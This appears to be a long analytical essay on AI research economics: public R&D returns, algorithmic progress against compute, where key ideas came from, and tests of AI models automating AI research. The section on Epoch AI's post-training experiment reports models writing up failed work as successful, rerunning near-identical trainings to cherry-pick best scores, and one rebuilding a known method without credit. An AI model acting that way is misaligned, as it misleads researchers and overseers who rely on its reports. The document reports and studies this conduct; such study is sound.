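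In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023), Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens identified large changes in American research budgets since the Second World War that did not simply reflect the state of the economy. They then tracked business productivity over the following years. They estimated that nondefense government research returned 150% to 300%, meaning that an extra dollar's worth of accumulated research raised yearly output by $1.50 to $3, though the gains took many years to appear. A later revision lowered the estimate to between 140% and 210%.

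Returns that high deserve some suspicion, since productivity has many causes and there were few large budget changes to study. The NIH study has a more convincing design but covers only medicine, where companies rely on patents far more than AI companies do. Neither study measures AI research, and an extra public dollar might achieve less in a field where companies already spend so much. It would achieve more if it paid for work that companies avoid. Still, the two studies support the general claim that public research produces large spillovers, often in areas nobody had planned.

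### How far an idea can go without much compute

Some fundamental AI research needs hardly any chips. A mathematician can use pen and paper to prove what a type of network can learn. Designing a better test of reasoning mainly takes thought. Interpretability researchers can study a model that a company has trained and released for download, so they don't have to pay for the training.

Researchers can also invent and test new training methods on small models. Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text, so a model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion tokens needs 1.2 × 10^20 operations. With the chip speed, 25% utilization and $2 hourly price used in an earlier section, the costs are:

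| Size of the training run | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 × 10^20 operations | about 135 | about $270 |
| 10^23 operations | about 112,000 | about $225,000 |
| 10^25 operations | about 11 million | about $22 million |

The median US government AI grant since 2013 was $304,000. If a group spent a tenth of that on chips, it could train the smallest of these models more than a hundred times, enough to test many unusual ideas. Training the middle-sized model once would use most of the grant. Training the largest once would cost as much as 72 such grants, and companies now train models well beyond that size.

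Researchers have to train large models to find out whether an improvement persists as models grow, to study abilities that appear only in large models, and to study reinforcement learning on long tasks, which works poorly if the starting model is weak. Good data can make up for some of the difference in size. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, performs about as well as xAI's Grok 4 on several tests with almost 90 times fewer weights, largely because its developers selected their training data carefully. But even that model, with 32 billion weights, is far beyond the budget of an ordinary university group.

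Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that universities can't compete with companies at the technological frontier. They want universities to concentrate on judging the quality of research, checking that others can reproduce it, and acting as a counterweight to private interests. They are right about the largest models, but a university that did only this work would give up many kinds of discovery it can still afford. Checking other people's work isn't necessarily easier. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code, so outsiders could not repeat the training even with the chips.

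A university group can therefore take a new idea from a proof or a $270 experiment to a fairly convincing result at medium size. After that, the group needs either a large allocation on a public machine or a company willing to interrupt its own plans to try the idea. Langford's group had trouble getting chips for such a test even inside Microsoft.

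## How much AI progress has come from new ideas rather than more computing power?

Language models have improved because developers used more compute and because they found methods that need less of it. By the standard historical estimate, better methods account for about 43% of the combined growth from these two sources since the early 2010s. But much of the gain from better methods appears only in large training runs, so it would not exist if compute hadn't grown.

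### Effective compute

Researchers put the two contributions on one scale by converting better methods into compute. A method that reaches the same result with half the compute is worth as much as twice the chips. Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose a company trains a model with 100 units of compute. A year later it uses 400 units, and its methods are three times as efficient, so its effective compute has grown 12-fold, from 100 units to 1,200.

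Efficiency is hard to measure because published models differ in date, size and training data all at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, separated these influences statistically. For 231 models from 2012 to 2023, they collected the publication date, the number of weights, the amount of training text and the prediction error on standard collections of English text. They then fitted a formula of roughly this form:

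error = A ÷ (N × g^t)^α + B ÷ (D × h^t)^β

N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens and t is the number of years since the start of the period. A, B, α and β describe how the error falls as models and datasets grow. The unknowns that matter here are g and h, the yearly gains in how efficiently models use weights and data. If newer models make smaller errors than their size and data would predict, the fitted value of g or h is higher. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the yearly gain in compute efficiency is g × h.

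Ho and colleagues tested how well about 90 versions of the formula predicted results they had left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

### Working out the 43%

Halving every eight months amounts to a gain of about 2.8 times a year (2^1.5). Over the same period, the physical compute used for training doubled about every six months, or quadrupled each year. Effective compute therefore grew about elevenfold a year (2.8 × 4).

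Because the two factors multiply, their contributions add up only on a logarithmic scale. Counted in doublings per year, the share of better methods is:

1.5 ÷ (1.5 + 2) = 0.43

The result is nearly the same for the totals from 2014 to 2023. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods had the same effect as a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Multiplied together, these gains equal about a 22-billion-fold increase, and better methods account for 42% of it on a logarithmic scale.

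Varying the halving time alone across its interval would put the share of progress from new ideas anywhere from 30% to 57%. The share also depends on how fast compute grows. Compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and using that rate would lower the share to 39%.

A share of effective compute is also different from a share of the improvement in the models. Ho and colleagues estimated each factor's share of the improvement by averaging how much it reduces the error across different combinations of factors already in place. They credit compute with 60% to 95% of the improvement and better methods with 5% to 40%. Larger models and datasets account for 81% of the improvement between a 2012 network and OpenAI's GPT-3. Between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, the figure is 93%, because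 the two models used similar methods and differed mainly in size.

### Newer estimates

More recent studies often measure what models can do rather than how well they predict text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 tests into a single scale of ability. It used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much ability rises with compute when the training method stays the same, and attributed any further rise among frontier models to better methods. The estimated gain from better methods was about six times a year, but it depends heavily on which Llama generation is used. The first two generations gave estimates of four or five times a year, and the third gave twenty.

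*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures a model's ability by how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks the model can complete with a 50% success rate. A simpler measure is how long it takes to train a model to the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better methods cut that time by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 each year.

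The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, published the highest estimate. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the least compute that any model had needed to reach each level of ability. At the cautious end, Tadepalli (2026) pooled four earlier estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that also covers post-training.

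| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Share of growth, if compute grows fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8× | 1.8× to 6.3× | 43% |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 1.5× to 7.5× | 40% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 2.5× | not given | 40% |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× | 48% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× | 56% |
| Epoch AI | 10× | 2× to 50× | 62% |
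| MIRI | 16× to 60× | | 67% to 75% |

People inside the companies give similar numbers. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about fourfold a year, according to the forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Models have also become cheaper to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts that gain at about threefold a year, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition.

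A gain of a few times a year is likely, but these studies share weaknesses. Parker Whitfill describes one in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025). If the labs with the most compute also have the best methods, a statistical fit will overstate the effect of compute and understate the effect of methods. If labs with little compute have better methods, the error is reversed. Epoch AI accepts that this problem could mean the true rate is as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

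MIRI's approach avoids the formula but often relies on very few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. That comparison alone would imply a fivefold efficiency gain per month, or about 240 million-fold per year.

Distillation can also inflate the figures. A small model that learns from a large one appears very efficient because the usual count leaves out the compute used to train the large one. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Some researchers exclude distilled models when they can identify them.

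Most of these studies also barely cover post-training, where companies have made some of their biggest recent gains. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved as much on some tests as they would have with about ten times more pretraining compute. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Yet GPT-5 scored higher on the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by about as much as the best models usually improve in a year. Better methods must explain most of that gain, although GPT-5 also uses more inference compute when it reasons at length.

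### Gains that appear only at large scale

A more basic problem is that a method may not have one fixed value. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new designs themselves to find out where the 22,000-fold gain came from. The oldest was the LSTM, which reads text one piece at a time and was the standard network before the transformer. They also tested the transformer and several later refinements to it.

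In small training runs, all the tested changes together made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the gains from each change on its own gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlap. Including estimates from other studies for better data, better ways of dividing text into tokens, and mixture-of-experts networks (which use only part of the network for each token) brought the total to about 76, which is still only about 1/290 of 22,000.

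They found most of the missing gain by comparing designs at different sizes. An LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. As the first section explained, a model's removable error falls roughly as C^(−b), where C is training compute. If a new design has a larger b than the old one, its advantage keeps growing:

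efficiency gain = k × C^(b_new ÷ b_old − 1)

Here k is a constant. If b is 25% larger for the new design, the gain grows as C^0.25, so it rises by about 41% with every fourfold increase in compute. If the largest model's compute quadruples each year, someone who compared that model with the old design would report about 41% algorithmic progress a year, even if nobody had invented anything since the new design appeared.

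Gundlach and colleagues find this effect in their own results. Mixture-of-experts transformers trained with ever more compute seem to become 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, so the rate of progress by that comparison is zero.

Extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, their results account for a total gain of 3,360 times. In logarithmic terms, 88% of that gain comes from two changes whose value depends on scale: the move from LSTMs to transformers, and a better division of compute between model size and training text, which DeepMind worked out in 2022.

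However, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated the trend a long way, by about five orders of magnitude. Their LSTM runs used fewer than 10^17 operations, less than a thousandth of the number in the $270 training run in the previous section. They also concede that researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. And scale cannot explain a case like GPT-5, where ability rose while training compute fell.

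Better data is another part of the explanation. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han trained small models with each year's published methods and each year's public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer model designs and training recipes made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Much of the improvement in data came from filtering. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, developers trained a separate model to predict which pages would be useful. Some of this work is inventive, but much of it is product work.

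Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly matters. They think its main benefit was making huge training runs possible, since networks become unstable and run out of memory as they grow. Measuring efficiency at small sizes doesn't capture that benefit. Patel and Han also suspect that carefully filtering training text helps large models less, because they can absorb plenty of mediocre text.

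### What happens to the 43%

If methods and compute were separate inputs, the 43% would show how much slower growth would have been without new methods. The small-scale experiments make a rough check possible. New methods were worth about 76 times more compute at small scale and 22,000 times at the largest scale, while compute grew a millionfold:

| Case | Growth in effective compute | Share of total, in logarithmic terms |
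|---|---|---|
| More compute with the old methods | 1,000,000× | 58% |
| New methods with little compute | about 76× | 18% |
| Extra gain from having both | about 290× | 24% |
| Total | 22 billion× | 100% |

The original figure combines the second and third rows. Researchers who kept using small amounts of compute could have achieved only about 18 percentage points of it. The other 24 required both a new idea and far more chips, so it makes little sense to credit either one alone. These numbers combine two studies that cover slightly different periods, and they rely on the long extrapolation, so the split could easily be off by ten percentage points.

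One of the four estimates Tadepalli pools is much lower. It counts only methods that help equally at every size, and gives a gain of 9% a year. By that measure, better methods would account for about 6% of progress. This is too strict for judging what research contributed, because it leaves out the transformer, even though transformers also beat LSTMs at small sizes.

The 58% for compute alone is probably too high. An LSTM has to process a text in order, so developers could not have spread its training across tens of thousands of chips as easily as they did with transformers. Investors also would not have paid for a millionfold increase in compute if the resulting models had been much worse.

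The sum also counts only the compute used in each released model's final training run, which is a small part of research compute. When earlier experiments produce a better method, the formula attributes the benefit to new ideas and omits the compute used in those experiments.

Labs already consider the effect of scale when they choose methods. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers test every proposed change to pretraining on a series of increasingly large models and accept it only if it reliably saves compute across the series without making training unstable or worsening other test results. This protects them from changes that stop working in larger models. But it could also lead a lab to reject a method that does poorly on the small models and would have helped only in models larger than any in the series. Gundlach and colleagues think such methods may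 exist, and that limits on compute would make them harder to discover.

If everyone stopped looking for new methods today, progress would probably slow by less than 43% at first, because compute would keep growing and designs that improve with scale would keep benefiting from it. The slowdown would become larger later, when the field needed another advance like the transformer and nobody had been working on one. Freezing compute instead would slow progress by more than 57%, because many existing ideas would stop gaining in value.

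The value of better methods to a company also depends on what it sells. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) studied the scores of 809 models on a broad knowledge test. Compute explained 77% of the best model's performance in the first period studied and 88% in the last. Methods shared across the field improved efficiency 7.5-fold, while the compute behind the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold.

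For smaller models, by contrast, the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score fell by a factor of 50, with shared methods and companies' private techniques contributing about equally. New methods therefore seem to matter most to a company that wants good models it can serve cheaply, while a company that wants the single best model needs the most chips. The study covers models only up to March 2025, so it includes few reasoning models.

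### Where five important ideas came from

Percentages also don't show who had the ideas or who paid for them. Five of these ideas are essential to current language models, and their histories differ a great deal.

Backpropagation calculates how much each weight in a network contributed to an error, working backward from the output, so that training can adjust all the weights at once. Paul Werbos developed a version of it in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard. It became widely known in 1986 through a *Nature* paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who worked at the University of California, San Diego, and Carnegie Mellon University. The US Office of Naval Research and a private charity, the System Development Foundation, supported their work when most AI money went to other approaches. Yann LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T's Bell Laboratories then built networks that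 read handwriting, and in 1996 banks began using them to process checks.

Attention lets a network give more weight to the earlier words that matter most for the word it is producing. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio introduced it for translation in 2014 at the Université de Montréal, mainly with Canadian public research money. Google Translate was using it two years later. In 2017 Google's researchers created the transformer by removing the older parts of the network and keeping attention as its core. Google put a transformer into its search engine in 2019, and OpenAI released ChatGPT, built on the same design, in 2022.

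Learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgments of its behavior. In 2008, Brad Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas at Austin, a public university, described a system that learned tasks such as Tetris from a human trainer's ratings. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that people could teach a simulated robot to do a backflip just by repeatedly choosing the better of two short clips. OpenAI was then a nonprofit funded by donations, and Google funded DeepMind. In January 2022, OpenAI made models trained this way the default for its paying customers. Its testers preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

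Scaling laws are the error curves described in the first section. Researchers at Bell Laboratories proposed in 1993 to predict how well a classifier would do with a lot of data by extrapolating from small experiments. A team at the Chinese search company Baidu found regular curves for deep learning in 2017. In January 2020, OpenAI published the version that became famous. Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in the company, but OpenAI had no commercial product until it began selling access to GPT-3 that June.

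Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning draws on the oldest research. In 1983 Andrew Barto, Richard Sutton and Charles Anderson at the University of Massachusetts published some of the basic methods of reinforcement learning, in work funded by the US Air Force. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and Google trained a language model on examples of its own written reasoning that led to correct answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a product that used large-scale reinforcement learning to train reasoning.

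| Idea | Early work and who paid | Early product | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | Harvard thesis, 1974; university researchers with US Navy and charitable money, 1986 | Check reading, 1996 | 22 years; 10 years |
| Attention | Université de Montréal with Canadian public money, 2014 | Google Translate, 2016 | 2 years |
| Transformer | Google, 2017 | Google Search, 2019 | 2 years |
| Human feedback | Public university in Texas, 2008; OpenAI's donors and Google, 2017 | OpenAI's models for customers, 2022 | 14 years; 5 years |
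| Scaling laws | AT&T, 1993; Baidu, 2017; OpenAI and its investors, 2020 | GPT-3, 2020 | 27 years; 3 years; 5 months |
| Reasoning by reinforcement learning | University of Massachusetts with US Air Force money, 1983; Stanford and Google, 2022 | OpenAI's o1, 2024 | 41 years; 2 years |

Companies that already sold products produced the transformer and o1, and did the early work on scaling laws. Google developed the transformer while working on translation, a service it already offered to the public. OpenAI had been earning revenue from ChatGPT for nearly two years when it released o1. Having products did not prevent either company from developing a major new method. But the transformer depended on attention, a technique developed at a public university, and o1 depended on decades of publicly funded research on reinforcement learning.

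The company work also reached customers sooner, usually within about three years, partly because companies choose problems close to their products and can use the answers themselves. The exception was scaling laws, which took 27 years to get from a proposal at Bell Laboratories to GPT-3.

A good idea may go unused for years because models are still too small to benefit from it, not because companies were slow to notice it. Epoch AI suggests that human feedback and reasoning training would probably have done little for a model as small as GPT-2, and became valuable only once models were much larger. Researchers still had to develop these methods before the chips that made them useful existed. For the three ideas with the longest university histories (backpropagation, human feedback and reinforcement learning), that work began at least ten years before a company could sell the result, longer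 than most investors would wait.

This list includes only ideas already known to have succeeded. It leaves out the many AI methods that the US government funded but that never led to a useful product, and the ideas that companies dropped without outsiders ever hearing of them. The five successes can show that public money and company money both produced essential ideas, but not which produces more of them per dollar.

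## Can companies keep advancing without funding speculative research?

Companies can keep using transformers, reinforcement learning and the other ideas behind current models without paying for new ones. A company that stopped speculative research would lose only what that research would have found, and people in the field disagree about how much that would be. Some expect known methods to keep improving as long as companies add chips and training. Others think current models lack something essential that refinement won't supply. Many people at frontier labs expect AI systems to find the next ideas themselves, in which case sales of current models would fund future research.

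### Known methods with more compute

The case for relying on known methods rests mainly on their record. Prediction error has kept falling as compute has grown, and reinforcement learning has improved models at many kinds of task that a computer can grade. Companies can extend both by buying more chips and by paying programmers, doctors or lawyers to write more tasks with graders. Critics have often named things that language models would never do, and later models of the same kind did many of them. A former frontier lab researcher quoted in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said of objections from earlier years that "they just turned out to be false."

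The best evidence for this view so far comes from mathematics in 2026. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A day later, the proof had been written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. That month, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast method for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog, they wrote that the method's main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

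These results make it hard to argue that language models can't produce new ideas. But OpenAI publishes little about how it trains its models, so outsiders can't tell how much of this ability comes from known methods and how much from recent discoveries by the company's researchers. Mathematics also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, because a computer can check a finished proof with certainty and with little computation.

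It is easy to check whether code passes its tests, but writing such code is only one step toward a finished software product. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives Claude Mythos Preview's score on SWE-Bench, a widely used programming test, as 93.9%, and faults in the test may explain much of the remainder. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, reports that the abilities useful for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. Yet the researchers Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

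If known methods are enough, a company can spend almost its whole research budget on larger training runs, better data and more graders. It would still want a few specialists who can recognize and copy other people's discoveries. The view that known methods are enough would be much weaker if a new generation of models used several times more compute but improved clearly less than the scaling curves predict. It would also be weaker if a lab with fewer chips took the lead with a new method, or if models stayed poor at tasks that have no grader even after heavy training on them.

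### The case for a missing idea

Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that AI was returning to an "age of research". In his account, researchers tried many approaches between about 2012 and 2020. Then companies learned that making language models bigger reliably improved them, which gave companies a low-risk way to invest, and nearly everyone spent the next five years building bigger models. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

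His main reason was that models generalize much worse than people. He compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and learns every known technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first, because companies train them on enormous numbers of problems similar to those in the tests. If he is right, scores on programming tests exaggerate how well models will do at unfamiliar work.

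Ou's more recent *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. Learning from a little practice is close to what Sutskever thought models were missing. Customers couldn't tell how Google and Anthropic achieved the improvement, but the result counts against him if it came from more training with existing methods, whereas he was right about the need for research if the companies had to invent something.

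Yann LeCun's objection is about what models learn from. In his talks he has compared a large language model with a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

That is roughly as much data as 30 trillion tokens of text, a typical training set for a large model. The child has read none of that text but knows that a cup falls when someone pushes it off a table. LeCun concludes that models need to learn from the physical world and not just from descriptions of it. The calculation is crude because successive moments of vision are nearly identical. People born blind also grow up with common sense, so the number of bytes can't be the whole explanation.

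LeCun's alternative is a world model that predicts a compact description of the next video frame instead of every pixel. Predicting every pixel would waste effort on details nobody can forecast, such as the movement of leaves. One part of the network condenses each frame into a description, and another part predicts the next description. In 2025 his colleagues at Meta trained such a model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then guide robot arms in unfamiliar laboratories to pick up and move new objects, succeeding roughly 65% to 80% of the time. The result is promising given how little robot data the model needed, but it is still far from a robot that can tidy a kitchen.

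Another of LeCun's arguments has held up poorly. He reasoned that a language model has some chance e of going wrong at each token, so an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is one in a thousand, fewer than 1% of 5,000-token answers would be right. The formula assumes that mistakes can't be repaired, but reasoning models often correct their own errors. The long proofs of 2026 would have been nearly impossible if the formula described them. His argument about the physical world has held up better, because mathematics and code consist of text, and progress in them doesn't show that models can control robots.

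If further progress depends on a missing idea, that would justify a larger budget for exploratory research, spread over several approaches because nobody knows which will work. The early tests could be cheap. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the deep learning boom, was trained on two graphics chips. Sutskever also pointed out that a small lab is less outmatched than it seems, since the big companies use much of their compute to serve customers. Even so, the $3 billion he said his company had raised would pay for only about four months of OpenAI's research compute at its 2025 rate of spending.

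Sutskever would have to reconsider if models trained only by published methods could learn an unfamiliar job with as little practice as a person needs. It would count against LeCun's view if a language-based model controlled robots well in homes it had never seen, or if world models did no better than a language-based model with the same compute.

### What researchers expect AI to automate

Third, AI systems might do the exploratory research. A company would sell its current models, spend the income on chips, and use its best models to look for better methods. Those methods would make the next models better at research.

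AI models already do some of the work of developing other models. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did this training from a fairly loose instruction. According to the same article, Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental work between major paradigm shifts, with people making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. That is a large claim, but it doesn't cover the paradigm shifts themselves, which companies hope to get from fundamental research.

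Researchers have made a similar distinction for years. The AI researchers interviewed for Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected engineering to be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 15 of them separated having ideas from carrying them out, often expecting the ideas to be harder. Two thought the difficulty lay in checking ideas. They reasoned that an AI system can easily produce a thousand, but that even people with decades of experience find it hard to pick out the few good ones.

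Most interviewees at frontier labs thought steady improvement would be enough to automate research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take a conceptual breakthrough to overcome. Lab researchers have better information because they see unreleased models, but they also work for companies whose investors welcome that view. Only 25 of the 182 people invited agreed to take part, so the proportions may not represent the field.

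### An experiment on choosing experiments

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models plan research when somebody else has chosen the problem. The model under test, called the Researcher, could describe experiments and read the results but couldn't write or run code. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, did the programming on a single H100 chip, so that the Researcher's own programming skill wouldn't affect its score.

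The eight tasks were new and unpublished, and covered work such as selecting training text, adapting an existing model and making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two attempted each task with the same budget and the same programming assistant, but without AI help in planning. The best human attempt at each task became the standard:

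compute multiplier = chip time the best expert needed ÷ chip time the model needed for the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of chip time to reach a result that took the best expert 40 hours. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert. The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

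Models had become much faster at reaching a good answer, but the quality of their final results improved more slowly. Regardless of how much compute a model used, its final score relative to the best expert doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant recent acceleration.

### An experiment on inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Epoch AI compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which human researchers had recently published and neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model that has read feedback on its failed attempt acts as the teacher for the same model without the feedback.

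On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But its technique made training much slower, and after adjusting for that, the gain that counted under the rules was 15%. Sol seems to have copied methods it already knew. Epoch AI's full report lists a 2% gain for Fable 5, which Owen and Bye treat as no improvement.

Both models wrote up their work as though it had succeeded. When progress stalled, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5's notes describe this as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. If a useless technique scores 50 on average, and luck moves each run up or down by about one point, the best of ten runs will score about 51.5, and a reader who sees only that run will think the technique works.

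Epoch AI also tried two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra did best by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several bad results. Neither fully matched the original, so implementing a method from a short description takes skill even when the idea is already available.

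### Why the results differ

An AI model beat the best of the experts in one experiment and barely improved on existing methods in the other, probably mainly because the tasks rewarded different things. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the AI systems' final submissions by originality. Many used standard recipes with different settings or combined published parts, and a few changed one of the parts. None contained a component new to the literature, and a search of about 1,600 other experiments from the best attempts found none either.

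But the human experts didn't invent any methods either. Of their submissions, 20% used standard recipes, 72% combined published parts and 8% modified a part. With one chip and 40 hours of computing, trying something new may have been a poor strategy for anyone. TasteVal therefore shows that Opus 5.5 is very good at applying and adapting existing methods, which takes up much of a researcher's week, but not whether people or models are better at inventing new ones.

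The human standards also differed. Epoch AI compared the models it tested with a published success, an idea that had already beaten many unpublished failures, while TasteVal's experts had to work on whatever problem they received. If Epoch AI had asked 24 experts to invent a post-training technique with 3,000 hours of chip time, most of them would probably also have fallen short of SDPO. The choice of models may also explain part of the gap, since Epoch AI didn't test Opus 5.5.

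Both experiments revealed a weakness in handling chance results. TasteVal's strongest human participants began by measuring how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to chance. This matters less when a task has a quick, precise score, as TasteVal's did. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the score on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance.

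This may also explain why AI can settle famous mathematical problems but still struggle to invent a training method. A mathematician or a model can discard a wrong proof as soon as a checker rejects it. Testing a new training method means paying for a training run, repeating it to rule out luck, and then checking whether the benefit holds in a larger model.

Other tests fit this explanation. According to the forum post *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Fable 5 set a record in a contest judged only on how quickly a small image classifier is trained. In 2026, the company Prime Intellect had several models work on training research. It saw large differences in how well they chose and interpreted experiments, but none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. Choosing which research is worth doing may be harder still. In Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, models pick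 the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time at its highest effort, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

The most realistic test so far also had the smallest sample. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of compute to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both.

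AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team, describes what went wrong. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, then dropped them after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first day and finished with more than half of their budget for running the models unspent. When their own automated reviews pointed out problems, they added caveats instead of changing course. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, and the team is known for doubting forecasts of explosive progress. But the unspent budgets and abandoned ideas don't depend on anyone's opinion of the papers.

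### Is research inside the labs getting faster?

Small experiments can't show whether AI is speeding up a whole company. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though some parts of the work were becoming automated while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that Google DeepMind's internal index of ability had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

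In an interview that The News International reported a few weeks later, on November 29, Google DeepMind head Koray Kavukcuoglu instead called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. He may have had newer models in mind, or wanted to impress investors. But both statements could also be true. If other sources of progress were contributing less, help from AI could be a major factor in the lab's gains while only keeping their pace steady.

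The evidence of a speed-up is clearer at Anthropic. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

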